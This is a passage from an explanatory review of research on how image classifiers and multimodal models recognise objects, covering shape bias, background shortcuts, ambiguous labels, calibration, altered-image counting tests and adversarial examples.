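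Doshi and colleagues also examined how one successful network, DINOv2, solves the pairs. DINOv2 is a vision transformer trained on images without labels or text, and it solved 44 pairs. When the researchers changed the middle layers so that each patch could exchange information only with patches one or two steps away, its score dropped sharply. The score hardly changed when they blocked the nearby patches and left only the distant ones. The supervised transformer depended less on distant patches.

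A high shape bias did not guarantee a good score on the anagrams. Training on restyled pictures raised shape bias considerably but left the anagram score almost unchanged. Adversarial training, which prepares a network for small image changes designed to fool it, had the same effect. Both methods make networks less responsive to texture, which is enough to raise the shape-bias ratio.

### Training with a child's eyesight

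Newborns see a blurred, low-contrast world with little colour, while networks usually train on sharp pictures from the start. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) collected measurements of human eyesight from birth to age 25 and altered the training pictures to follow the same progression. They tested the networks only on sharp pictures.

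On 1.5 million photographs, a ResNet-50 with ordinary training had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63%. One version of the developmental training raised shape bias to 0.70 and accuracy to 65%. A more demanding version reached 0.83 but lost about four points of accuracy, and the strongest reached 0.90. Lu and colleagues put human shape bias at about 0.90 for four-year-olds and 0.96 for adults.

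Blur mattered less than earlier research had assumed. Training with only the development of sharpness gave a shape bias of 0.41, while training with only the development of contrast sensitivity gave 0.73. Removing weak contrasts tends to take away faint surface detail but leave the main structure of an object. The network chose by shape less often when the researchers presented the same degrees of impairment in random order.

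Besides cue-conflict images, Lu and colleagues used pictures of scenes whose contents together form a hidden shape, and counted how often a network named the shape. The ordinary ResNet-50 did so 8.7% of the time. A ResNet-50 trained on restyled pictures scored only 14.3%, although networks of this kind have some of the highest shape-bias scores. The network with the strongest developmental training scored 36.2%. The best multimodal model in the comparison, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 21.2%, but the multimodal models tested are now old. Lu and colleagues describe the task as effortless for people, so 36.2% is still a poor result.

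These experiments contradict the idea that convolutional networks have a built-in preference for texture. The same ResNet-50 design can have a shape bias of 0.34 or 0.90, depending on how researchers train it. With ordinary ImageNet training, however, networks depend more than people do on fine detail, including texture, and many make poor use of how an object's parts fit together.

"Shape-biased" is also an incomplete description of people. When Burgert and colleagues cut images into nine large squares and shuffled them, which destroys an object's overall shape, people kept 96.5% of their accuracy. People can use the arrangement of parts when it is the only cue, as in the anagrams, and manage without it when the parts are recognisable. They differ from a basic ResNet-50 as much in this flexibility as in any fixed preference.

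### Background and viewpoint

A classifier can also use what surrounds an object. Volkov and colleagues tested this using the boxes their annotators had drawn for ReImageNet. They cut out every boxed object and ran several models on the 96,051 crops, which on average covered a third of the original picture.

| Model | Whole picture | Largest object only | Every object |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.4% | 80.6% | 58.0% |
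| EfficientNetV2 | 88.3% | 79.6% | 63.7% |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | 89.0% | 82.2% | 71.4% |
| Gemma 4 (multimodal language model) | 75.4% | 69.8% | 59.7% |

EVA-02, the supervised classifier, lost 33 points on the full set of crops. Volkov and colleagues attribute this loss to removing scene context, but it has other causes. EVA-02 is right on a whole picture if it names any of the listed objects, but on a crop it has to name one particular object, which may be tiny. When only the largest object from each picture was tested, the loss was 11 points.

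Another of their tests suggests much of the loss has little to do with background. They expanded each crop as far as possible without touching another boxed object, and left out objects whose boxes overlapped. These crops covered 82% of the picture on average, so they kept most of the background. EVA-02 scored 77.8% on them, almost 14 points below its score on whole pictures.

Gemma 4 scored 16 points below EVA-02 on whole pictures but slightly above it on the full set of crops. Volkov and colleagues suggest that supervised networks do badly on crops because they train on full ImageNet photographs, while multimodal models learn from more varied pictures.

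People use surroundings too. Two ImageNet photographs show a white cream on someone's skin. In one, the stripes on the face and what looks like a festival in the background suggest body paint. In the other, a beach and a bikini suggest sunscreen. Volkov and colleagues say the cream could be either substance in both photographs, and that annotators can only make an educated guess from the context. The crop test was run only on models, so it can't show whether EVA-02 depends on background more than a person does.

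Doshi and colleagues used a separate test to measure how far a network relies on the main object instead of the background. Scores on this test had a correlation of 0.76 with the anagram scores, which measure whole-object recognition, but only 0.32 with shape bias. Networks that are better at recognising whole objects thus tend to rely less on the background, though a correlation across 86 networks doesn't show that one ability causes the other.

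Volkov and colleagues also marked objects that appear as drawings, toys or sculptures, and objects that a person can identify only by reading text in the picture. The next table covers photographs with a single listed class:

| Model | All such pictures | Drawings, toys and sculptures | Identified by text |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2 | 88.8% | 79.0% | 82.0% |
| EVA-02 | 91.5% | 87.3% | 95.4% |
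| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | 89.7% | 85.9% | 96.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.9% | 75.6% | 87.3% |
| Qwen3-VL | 76.0% | 74.6% | 91.6% |

Every model did worse on drawings and similar pictures, but EfficientNetV2 lost almost ten points while the multimodal language models lost about two. With only 410 such pictures, a two-point loss could be chance. EVA-02 still scored about 12 points higher than GPT-5.4 on these pictures, so the smaller loss doesn't mean the multimodal models are better at recognising drawings.

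Text in the picture helped every model in the table except EfficientNetV2. A person who can't tell what is in a bottle reads the label, and models trained with language can do something similar, although written words can also mislead them. There were only 284 pictures with text, but Qwen3-VL's gain of more than 15 points is too large for the small sample to explain.

Older tests of unusual views have become much easier for networks. The ResNet-50 that researchers used to select the pictures for ImageNet-A scores zero on it by design. When Volkov and colleagues estimated the test's labelling errors, two newer models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2, gave the same answer on 3,541 of the 7,500 pictures. That answer matched the recorded label for 85% of them, so each model must score at least 40%. Their real scores may be much higher, because this figure leaves out pictures that only one of them got right,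 and some of the recorded labels are wrong.

The same calculation gives at least 58% for both models on ObjectNet's 18,574 photographs of oddly placed household objects. These minimums don't show that networks now recognize objects from unusual views as well as people do. In the Plymouth experiments, people with unlimited time did much better than CoCa on ObjectNet pictures, but CoCa is an older model and the researchers had selected pictures that people found easy to name.

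### Shortcuts

Background is often a useful cue, but it can let a classifier label an image correctly without recognising the object. Background used this way is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not make the label true. The networks that predicted "desktop computer" for a desk without one had probably learned a shortcut, since a monitor and a mouse usually appear with a computer.

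Shortcuts are a particular concern in medicine, and *SHORTKIT-ML* lists several documented cases. Some networks used chest drains as a sign of a collapsed lung. Doctors insert drains to treat that condition, so a network that relies on them will detect patients already in treatment and may miss those who still need a diagnosis. In another case, the identity of the scanner perfectly predicted the hip fracture labels.

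X-rays also differ in contrast and sharpness. If a collection's X-rays of COVID-19 patients happen to be sharper than the others, a network can learn to detect sharpness instead of disease. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks built to find such differences in collections of chest X-rays. The study scored them by AUC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen positive X-ray a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

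On one collection of X-rays, the five detector networks had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.56, so they could barely tell the two groups apart. After the researchers added an artificial difference in appearance between the groups, all five reached 1.00, even though nothing about the patients' lungs had changed. Hospital staff who saw only the second result might conclude that they had a perfect test for the disease.

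Researchers often look for shortcuts with heatmaps, which mark the parts of a picture that most affect a network's output. They can also hide the relevant part of the picture and check whether the network still succeeds. *Mask of Truth* reports such experiments on chest X-rays and photographs of the back of the eye. The X-ray results gave strong evidence that networks used irrelevant regions. In tests for the eye disease glaucoma, accuracy showed no sign of a shortcut, but according to the paper one may still be present. Heatmaps can't rule out a shortcut either, because a network may use the wrong feature within the right region.

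### Different pictures, different cues

Texture can be a valid cue rather than a shortcut. Wrinkled grey skin is good evidence of an elephant, and surface patterns are the most important cue in some kinds of picture. Burgert and colleagues repeated their cue-removal experiment with ResNet-50s trained on everyday photographs, medical images, and satellite or aerial images, using five collections of each.

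The networks for everyday photographs lost the most accuracy when shape was disrupted, and little when texture or colour was reduced. In most of the medical collections, which included skin, blood cells and tissue samples, removing colour lowered accuracy substantially. The chest X-rays were already grey. The networks for satellite and aerial images relied on texture more than the others did, and also lost accuracy without colour. Many of their classes, such as fields and residential areas, have a typical pattern but no typical outline.

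Burgert and colleagues did not test people on the medical and satellite pictures, so their results don't show whether a dermatologist or an expert in aerial photographs uses the same cues. The results do show that relying more on shape does not help with every task. Burgert and colleagues also cite Lucieri and others, who studied the classification of skin lesions and warned that pushing medical networks towards shape may be counterproductive.

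## Ambiguous images and the confidence of classifiers

People call a picture ambiguous when its cues are too weak to identify an object or when they fit more than one answer. The term covers three situations, and a sensible observer would report something different in each.

### Three kinds of ambiguity

A photograph that is blurred or taken from far away provides poor evidence. A brown shape at the far side of a field may be a dog or a deer. It is one or the other, and a sharper photograph would show which. The observer should give a probability ("probably a deer") or ask for a better picture.

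The duck-rabbit is a drawing of a head with two long projections that can be seen as a duck's bill or a rabbit's ears. The lines are all clear, so a better copy would not settle which animal it shows. Most people see one animal at a time and switch between them, which is why psychologists call such drawings bistable figures. The correct answer is that the drawing can be seen either way. "Probably a duck" would be a mistake, because there is no fact about which animal it really is.

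The category "bagel" has a vague boundary, so people who can all see that a ring of dough is unbaked may still disagree about whether it already counts as a bagel. No photograph can settle that disagreement, but an observer can describe the object ("an unbaked bagel") or state the rule they are using.

Vasudevan and colleagues had five reviewers check ViT-3B's mistakes. When the network gave an answer that no earlier panel had judged, each reviewer voted, and the group discussed every case without a unanimous verdict. They recorded the majority view, or "unclear" after a tie. Discussion often helped because one reviewer had spotted evidence that the others had missed, but it can't make a vague class more precise. ImageNet's "bake shop", for example, includes baked goods as well as bakeries.

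A supervised classifier can represent all three kinds of ambiguity in only one way, with softmax outputs near 0.5 for two classes. A multimodal language model could describe in words which kind an image has.

### Labels that record disagreement

A single recorded label hides any disagreement among the people who looked at the picture. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) preserves this disagreement for the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes, such as cat, deer, ship and truck. The pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels, so people disagree about them more than about sharp photographs.

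Each participant classified 200 pictures by clicking on one of the ten names, with no time limit. The researchers included an obvious picture every 20 trials and discarded the answers of 14 people who failed too many of these. That left 511,400 judgements, about 51 per picture. The shares of people who chose each class became the picture's soft label. If 30 of 50 people choose "cat" and 20 choose "dog", the soft label is 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog. The set of soft labels is called CIFAR-10H.

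Most of the pictures were not very ambiguous. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) measured how far people's answers departed from each picture's original label, and more than 80% of the pictures scored below 0.1. As networks became more accurate, their remaining errors were increasingly on pictures that people disagreed about.

A soft label doesn't show why people disagreed, since each person clicked only once per picture. A 60–40 split can come from people who were all unsure, or from people who were all certain but defined the two classes differently.

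Peterson and colleagues then trained eight kinds of convolutional network on these pictures, once with soft labels and once with the original single labels. They tested the networks on other CIFAR-10 pictures and on ImageNet-Far, a set of ImageNet photographs of related but different things, such as zebras labelled "horse" and gazelles labelled "deer". The table shows the loss used in training, calculated against the single correct label.

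| | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-10, loss | ImageNet-Far, accuracy | ImageNet-Far, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on single labels | 83.5% | 0.7 | 49.4% | 2.9 |
| Trained on soft labels | 84.5% | 0.5 | 51.4% | 1.8 |

Accuracy rose by only one or two points. The loss fell much more, because the networks trained on soft labels were far less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right. Their second choices also matched people's more often. The researchers compared other ways of softening labels and concluded that the benefit came from matching human uncertainty, not just from spreading the label over several classes.

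Soft labels take a lot of work to collect, however. Gathering 51 judgements for every training image in ImageNet-1k would take about 65 million clicks, from people who would first have to learn the 1,000 classes.

### Why single labels reward overconfidence

Suppose that 60% of viewers call a photograph of water a lake, 40% call it the sea, and the dataset records "lake". One model gives 0.97 to lake and 0.03 to sea. Another gives 0.60 and 0.40, exactly like the viewers. The loss against a soft label weights each class by the share of viewers who chose it:

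loss = −(0.6 × ln p(lake) + 0.4 × ln p(sea)).

For the confident model this is 0.6 × 0.03 + 0.4 × 3.51, or 1.42.

| Output for lake | Loss against the single label | Loss against the viewers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 1.42 |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

With a single label, the model least like the viewers gets the lowest loss, because the dataset records the majority's answer as if everyone had agreed. If the dataset contained 100 such photographs and recorded one randomly chosen viewer's answer for each, about 60 labels would be "lake" and 40 "sea". The average losses would then be 1.42 and 0.67 again, and training would push a model towards giving "lake" a probability of 0.60. Peterson and colleagues argue more generally that single labels are a good basis for training if they are drawn from the full range of people's answers, but not if they are always the most common answer.

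### Calibration

Another way to judge a classifier's confidence is to compare it with how often the classifier is right. A classifier is well calibrated if, among the images to which it assigns a confidence of 0.8, about 80% of its answers are correct. Suppose a classifier gives these results on 1,000 images:

| Stated confidence | Images | Correct answers | Hit rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
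| 0.95 | 500 | 450 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.75 | 300 | 180 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 0.55 | 200 | 90 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

This classifier is overconfident at every confidence level. Its expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the share of images at each level: 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.09. A perfectly calibrated classifier has an error of 0.

Researchers can often correct poor calibration without retraining the network. Temperature scaling divides all of a network's scores by one number, T, before the softmax step. The toy network with scores of 2, 1 and 0 gave Sealyham terrier an output of 0.665. With T = 2 the output drops to 0.506, and with T = 0.5 it rises to 0.867. The classes stay in the same order, so accuracy doesn't change.

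Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried this on a version of EVA-02 in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*. They chose T using half of ImageNet's validation set, and on the other half the calibration error fell from 0.262 to 0.030. The original error must have come mostly from too little confidence. EVA-02 is wrong on only about a tenth of ImageNet images, so complete certainty about every answer would have produced an error of about 0.1.

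The corrected confidence is reliable for images like those used to choose T. Hao and colleagues do not claim this for images from a different source, and such a shift could undo the correction. The corrected confidence also estimates the chance that a prediction matches the recorded label, which on ImageNet is often wrong. If every photograph that splits viewers 60–40 between lake and sea has the label "lake", a calibrated classifier will be almost certain about all of them.

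### Declining to answer

A classifier with useful confidence values can refer an image to a person or another program when its confidence is low. The classifier in the calibration table is right on 72% of all images. If it answers only at a confidence of 0.95, it is right on 90% of the images it answers, but it refers half of all images. Any such rule gives up some answers for higher accuracy, and someone has to decide how much worse an error is than a referral.

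Confidence helps in choosing which answers to check only if it tends to be higher for answers that are more likely to be right. A classifier that is right 90% of the time and assigns every image a confidence of 0.90 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no help. EVA-02's confidence is more useful, because the model's accuracy rose steadily with it even before the correction.

Hao and colleagues used confidence to divide work between two models. A small model classifies each image first. A larger model then takes over, unless past results show that it would do hardly any better when the small model is that confident. When they paired two of the best ImageNet classifiers in this way, the pair was more accurate than either alone.

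Multimodal language models can state their confidence in words, but those statements may be useless for deciding when to refer a picture. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) gave models pictures of familiar things with something altered, such as a dog with five legs, and asked them to count. When two of the models were also asked how confident they were, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reported an average of 98% and was right 16% of the time, while o4-mini reported 85% and was right 20% of the time. Asking again didn't expose the problem, because the models gave their most common answer in 93% of repeated runs. Newer models count better in such pictures, but that doesn't show that their stated confidence is more reliable.

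### Images that belong to no class

When an image shows nothing on the label list, the only correct response is to decline to classify it. ViT-3B instead labeled a chinchilla, which is not on ImageNet's list, as a hamster. Mistakes of this kind also made up 10.4% of the remaining ImageNet errors of Greedy Soups, a more accurate network. Vasudevan and colleagues suggest training models to account for unfamiliar classes.

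The simplest way to detect an unfamiliar image is to reject any whose highest softmax output is low. That would fail on the teapot from the toy example, whose scores were all ten points lower than the terrier's but produced the same softmax outputs. A detector can instead use the scores before softmax removes that difference. The sum of their exponentials was 11.1 for the terrier but only 0.0005 for the teapot, so a threshold between the two would separate them. Another method compares the network's internal description of the image with those of its training images and rejects the image if none is close.

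Real networks don't always give unfamiliar things low scores. A chinchilla looks so much like a hamster that a network may give it a high hamster score and place it close to the hamsters in the training set. A teapot among terriers should therefore be easier to detect than a chinchilla among hamsters. Images designed to produce high confidence are even harder to detect.

The relabelled versions of ImageNet either exclude such images from scoring or count any answer as correct, so a model that recognised them all as unfamiliar would score no higher than one that confidently labelled them all.

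### Illusions and altered objects

Tests with altered pictures show what models do when a clear image contradicts what they have learned to expect. Vo and colleagues' test, VLMBias, has seven tasks. Five involve counting parts of something familiar, such as the legs of an animal that has one too many, the stripes on an Adidas-style logo with four instead of three, or the pieces on a chessboard with one missing. Another uses a patterned grid in which one cell breaks the pattern, and the last uses optical illusions.

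Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about unaltered familiar pictures correctly, but averaged 17.05% across the seven tasks. About three quarters of their answers were the ones expected for the familiar version of the picture. The illusion task raises the average, because half its pictures are unaltered and guessing scores 50%. The models averaged 11.4% on the other six tasks, and 2.1% on the one with animals.

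The illusions were drawings such as the Ebbinghaus figure, in which two equal circles look unequal because of the circles around them. Unlike a bistable figure, each has a correct answer that can be checked with a ruler. The researchers also drew false versions in which, for example, the two circles differ in size.

| Model | Real illusion | False illusion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92.2% | 5.1% |
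| o3 | 91.7% | 9.1% |
| o4-mini | 90.4% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2% | 26.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 42.7% | 65.9% |

Four of the models mostly gave the textbook answer, that the circles are equal, whichever version they were shown. A high score on famous illusions is therefore poor evidence that a model sees them accurately. A person who falls for the illusion makes the opposite mistake, calling equal circles unequal, and is usually right when they really are unequal. Sonnet 3.7's scores lean toward this human pattern, but a slight preference for answering "no" could have the same effect.

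Newer models do much better on VLMBias as a whole. Vo and colleagues measured GPT-5's score, and the other scores come from ByteDance's *Seed2.0* page, which presents the company's own models.

| Model | VLMBias score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.4 (high setting) | 42.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high setting) | 73.5% |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 77.4% |
| Seed2.0 Lite (April 2026) | 80.6% |

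ByteDance has a stake in the ranking, and since the test pictures are public, developers may have trained models on them or on similar ones. Even so, models from two companies scored above 70%, so it is wrong to describe this weakness as a fixed limit of multimodal models.

Recent models still tend to give the usual number of parts instead of the number in the picture. *CounterCount* (2026) tested 16 models on pairs of synthetic pictures that differ only in the number of some part. Accuracy fell from 91.6% on the normal pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones, and most wrong answers gave the usual number. People scored close to 100%. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) found a larger drop in GPT-5's counting accuracy, from 93.2% to 15.1%, and nearly all the errors were the expected answer. Altering a picture doesn't always lower accuracy, though. On the paper's industrial pictures, GPT-5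 scored 85.1% on the altered versions and 72.6% on the originals.

### Did expectation override the image?

When a model says that a five-legged dog has four legs, expectation may have overridden what it detected, or the model may have failed to make out the legs and fallen back on the usual number. The answer is "four" either way, so it doesn't show which happened.

Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the image-processing part of a small version of LLaVA-OneVision. The classifier could tell four-legged from five-legged animals 95% of the time. The complete model was right only 50% of the time and answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged animals. The researchers conclude that the language part overrode evidence that the image part had captured.

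That experiment may be flawed, because an image generator made the five-legged animals by editing four-legged ones, and the simple classifier may have learned the shortcut of detecting traces of the editing. The complete model also did poorly on plain rectangles, where it had little reason to expect either answer. It told four rectangles from five only 66% of the time, while the simple classifier was right 99% of the time, so some of the complete model's trouble must be with counting itself.

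*CounterCount* also concludes that models have the visual evidence but underuse it. *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) supports this view with an experiment that sampled eight answers per picture from three models. The share of pictures with at least one correct answer was 15 to 22 percentage points higher than with a single answer, which the paper takes as a sign that the models had perceived the right answer all along. But guessing also raises this share. A model that ignores the picture and says "five legs" one time in 20 will be right on 5% of five-legged animals with one try, and on 34% at least once in eight tries.

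A better test is to change the expectation without changing the object. When Vo and colleagues wrote the subject's name, such as "Adidas", above each picture, average accuracy fell from 17.1% to 12.6%. The objects were the same, so expectation must have caused at least some of the errors.

They also tried to weaken the expectation by showing o4-mini a four-legged and a five-legged example and telling it that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. The share of its answers that gave the usual number fell from 97% to 13%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8%, because most of its answers were now other wrong numbers. With the same help, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10% to 61%, though it may have repeated the "five" from the example, which was right for most of the animals. Expectation explains why the wrong answers are so often the usual number, but at least for o4-mini, weakening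 it was not enough to produce correct counts.

The pictures were clear enough to interpret. Molmo-72B, which can mark the position of each thing it counts, was right on 90% of the animals when it marked positions.

People also rely on expectation. Vo and colleagues showed 78 people animals with normal and altered numbers of legs:

| Viewing time | Correct on altered animals | Gave the usual number |
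|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 50% | 34% |
| 0.5 seconds | 70% | 18% |
| 1 second | 83% | 14% |
| 2 seconds | 94% | 5% |

After the shortest glimpse, about two thirds of people's wrong answers were the usual number, which is a reasonable guess. Suppose one dog picture in 10,000 shows a dog with five legs, and a quick glimpse gives the wrong count 1% of the time. A viewer who thinks they saw five legs should still answer four, because mistaken glimpses of normal dogs are about 100 times as common as real five-legged dogs. A longer look makes mistakes rarer, so the viewer should then trust the count.

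People made that adjustment within two seconds. The comparison with the models favors people, however, because they knew in advance they would have to count legs, and half the animals they saw were altered, so they could learn to expect unusual numbers. The models had no such practice in the main test, but they had the whole picture available for as long as they processed it. When reasoning models reasoned at greater length, they gave the animal's usual number of legs less often, but their accuracy peaked at about 40% and then fell. Harder pictures may have caused both the longer reasoning and the errors.

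## Images made to mislead a classifier

Researchers can alter a photograph of a school bus so slightly that people notice no difference, but a network that recognised the bus in the original classifies the altered version as an ostrich. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported this effect in AlexNet and other networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, and called the altered pictures adversarial examples. They made one from every picture they tried.

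The change itself is an adversarial perturbation. If x is the list of pixel values in the original picture and δ the list of changes, the altered picture is

x′ = x + δ, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

The limit ε is usually written as a fraction of 255, because ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. With ε = 4/255, each value can go up or down by at most 4. The limit is meant to keep the correct label the same, so that a new answer from the network counts as a mistake.

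Random noise and adversarial perturbations both change every pixel, but a program computes an adversarial perturbation to mislead a particular network. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% correctly. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to 0%.

The photographs in ImageNet-A are unaltered, but they also mislead networks. Nonsense images are synthetic patterns that show no object, but that a network classifies as a familiar one.

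Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that an image counts as an adversarial example if someone designed it to cause a mistake, even if the manipulation is visible or affects people. If the definition required people to be unaffected, no experiment could find an adversarial example that works on them.

### Why tiny changes add up

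Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the effect with a very simple classifier. It has one score, which it calculates by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding up the results. Changing the picture by δ therefore changes the score by

w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ.

Suppose that the picture has the usual 150,528 values, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and that the weights have an average size of 0.01. Every value now moves by 4/255 in the harmful direction, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Each one adds only about 0.00016 to the score, but together they add

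150,528 × 0.01 × 4/255 ≈ 23.6.

In the toy network with three classes, a lead of one point was enough to put Sealyham terrier ahead of whippet.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights are equally large and each value moves up or down at random, the weighted sum typically shifts by 0.01 × 4/255 × √150,528, or about 0.06. That is nearly 400 times smaller than the shift when every change pushes the sum in the same direction. This is why a network can tolerate noise that ruins a picture for people, yet misclassify an image after a change that people can't see.

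Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks, though more complicated than one weighted sum, behave in a nearly linear way because designers build them from nearly linear parts to make training easier. In support, they showed that a linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6% got 99% of the perturbed digits wrong. They also found that a quick one-step calculation, which is exact only for a linear classifier, reliably misled deep networks. In their best-known example, GoogLeNet classified a panda as a gibbon after its pixel values changed by about the smallest step an image file can store. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, reports that one-step perturbations like these produced top-1 error rates of 63 to 69% on ImageNet.

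Later measurements contradict part of this linear account. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced how a network's calculation changes on the way from a picture to its perturbed version. The network switched between linear formulas along the way, and did so more often in the adversarial direction than in a random one, whereas a strictly linear network would use one formula throughout. Many small changes could still add up when they all push the same way, since this can also happen in a network that is only roughly linear.

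*Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images* lists further proposed explanations, including sharply curved boundaries between classes and networks that are too inflexible. All of these attribute the problem to the classifier, but they leave open whether the weights that a perturbation exploits respond to anything real in the pictures.

### Flaws in the network or features people miss

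Szegedy and colleagues found that perturbations computed for one network often misled others, even when the networks had different designs or had learned from different pictures. This suggests that adversarial examples don't come from accidental flaws unique to each network. On handwritten digits, perturbations that misled one classifier every time gave other classifiers error rates from 2% to 87%.

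Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that different networks share these weaknesses because they learn the same real patterns. By a feature they mean any number that can be calculated from a picture, such as a measure of how furry it looks. Let f(x) be the feature's value for picture x, and let y be +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat. The feature is useful if

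average of y × f(x) > 0,

which means that it tends to be high for dogs and low for cats. It is robust if the average stays positive when the worst allowed perturbation has changed each picture. Suppose the average is 0.5. If a perturbation can lower y × f(x) by at most 0.1, the worst average is 0.4 and the feature is robust. If a perturbation can lower it by 0.8, the worst average is −0.3, so the feature now points to the wrong animal. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature of the second kind non-robust. It helps on ordinary pictures, and ordinary training has no reason to avoid it.

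To test whether such features exist, they ran this experiment:

1. They trained a network in the ordinary way.
2. For each training picture, they chose a class at random, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog, and perturbed the picture slightly so that the network gave that answer.
3. They labelled the perturbed picture with the new class. To a person, the resulting collection looks wrongly labelled, with dogs called cats and ships called frogs.
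4. They trained a new network from scratch on this collection alone.
5. They tested the new network on unaltered pictures with the correct labels.

If the perturbations had only exploited flaws in the first network, the second should have learned nothing of use. In fact it did well, both on CIFAR-10 and on a simplified version of ImageNet:

| Pictures used for training | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
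|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, with random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, with each class relabelled as one particular other class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that people can't see but that also occur in real cats. A little information about visible features may leak into the random labels, but Gabriel Goh found that this yields only a little accuracy.

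The result in the last row is even more surprising, because if every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a network can learn to call anything that looks like a dog a cat, and will then be wrong about every dog in the test. The networks still scored far above chance, so they had learned the invisible patterns even though the visible ones also predicted the training labels.

Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that non-robust features explain every adversarial example. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who made perturbations that mislead one network but not others trained the same way. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both experiments on CIFAR-10. Training on pictures with ordinary adversarial perturbations and random labels gave 62.0% accuracy, close to the original result. Training on pictures with Nakkiran's kind of perturbation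 gave 11.3%, hardly better than guessing. Crawford and colleagues call these perturbations bugs because they contain almost nothing that another network can learn from.

Bugs are also more fragile than ordinary perturbations. When the researchers flipped, cropped or slightly rotated the pictures and varied their colours, about 86% of the bugs stopped working and the network gave the correct answer again, while ordinary perturbations kept their effect about 95% of the time.

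To see how common bugs are, Crawford and colleagues tested each successful perturbation on four more networks that differed from the first only in their random starting weights. They compared how far the perturbation moved these networks' outputs with the usual difference in output between pictures of the two classes. With ε = 3/255, about 40% of the perturbations moved the outputs by less than a tenth of that difference. With ε = 8/255, only 0.2% did. Each explanation is therefore right for some perturbations, and shared features account for nearly all the larger ones.

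It is less clear how foreign these features are to human vision. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them respond to small parts of things people do recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A small change can disturb such a part without changing how the animal looks as a whole. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they should be called features, arguing that if they were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good general descriptions of images from them alone. That is a stricter standard than Ilyas and colleagues used, and failing it wouldn't invalidate their result, because a pattern can help to classify CIFAR-10 pictures without being useful for much else.

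### Whether people are immune

If perturbations contain real patterns, people might respond to them too. Elsayed and colleagues tested this with 38 people and photographs from ImageNet. They computed each perturbation to mislead ten networks at once, since one that misleads many networks is more likely to mislead another. They also added a filter in front of the networks to imitate the blur of the human eye. They limited the perturbations to 32/255, which is large enough for people to notice but too small to change what the picture shows.

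Participants saw a picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by patterned masks, and then chose between two names, such as "cat" and "dog". Some pictures had a perturbation computed to push networks towards the wrong name. Others had the same kind of perturbation turned upside down, which distorts the picture about as much but no longer lines up with it. The upside-down version changed fewer than 1.5% of the answers from networks that had not been used to compute the perturbations.

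The experiment used three pairs of animals or vegetables, and most people did more than one pair. In 61 of the 91 cases, a person was less accurate with the upright perturbation than with the upside-down one. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with the same design and numbers of participants, and puts the average increase in errors at 4 to 9 percentage points.

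Elsayed and colleagues also made people choose between two wrong names for a picture, such as "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". For all three pairs of names, people picked the targeted name more than half the time. This suggests that the perturbation didn't just make the pictures harder to see.

Some of the extra errors may have occurred simply because perturbations this large cover up details that people need. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, the error rate was still 13.5% with upright perturbations and 8.9% with the control.

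Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to predict the machine's label for each image. In eight experiments with five sets of adversarial images, including nonsense images, people picked the machine's label over other labels more often than chance. Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed these data and ran five new experiments. They concluded that the agreement was weak and depended on which images and alternative labels the experimenters chose.

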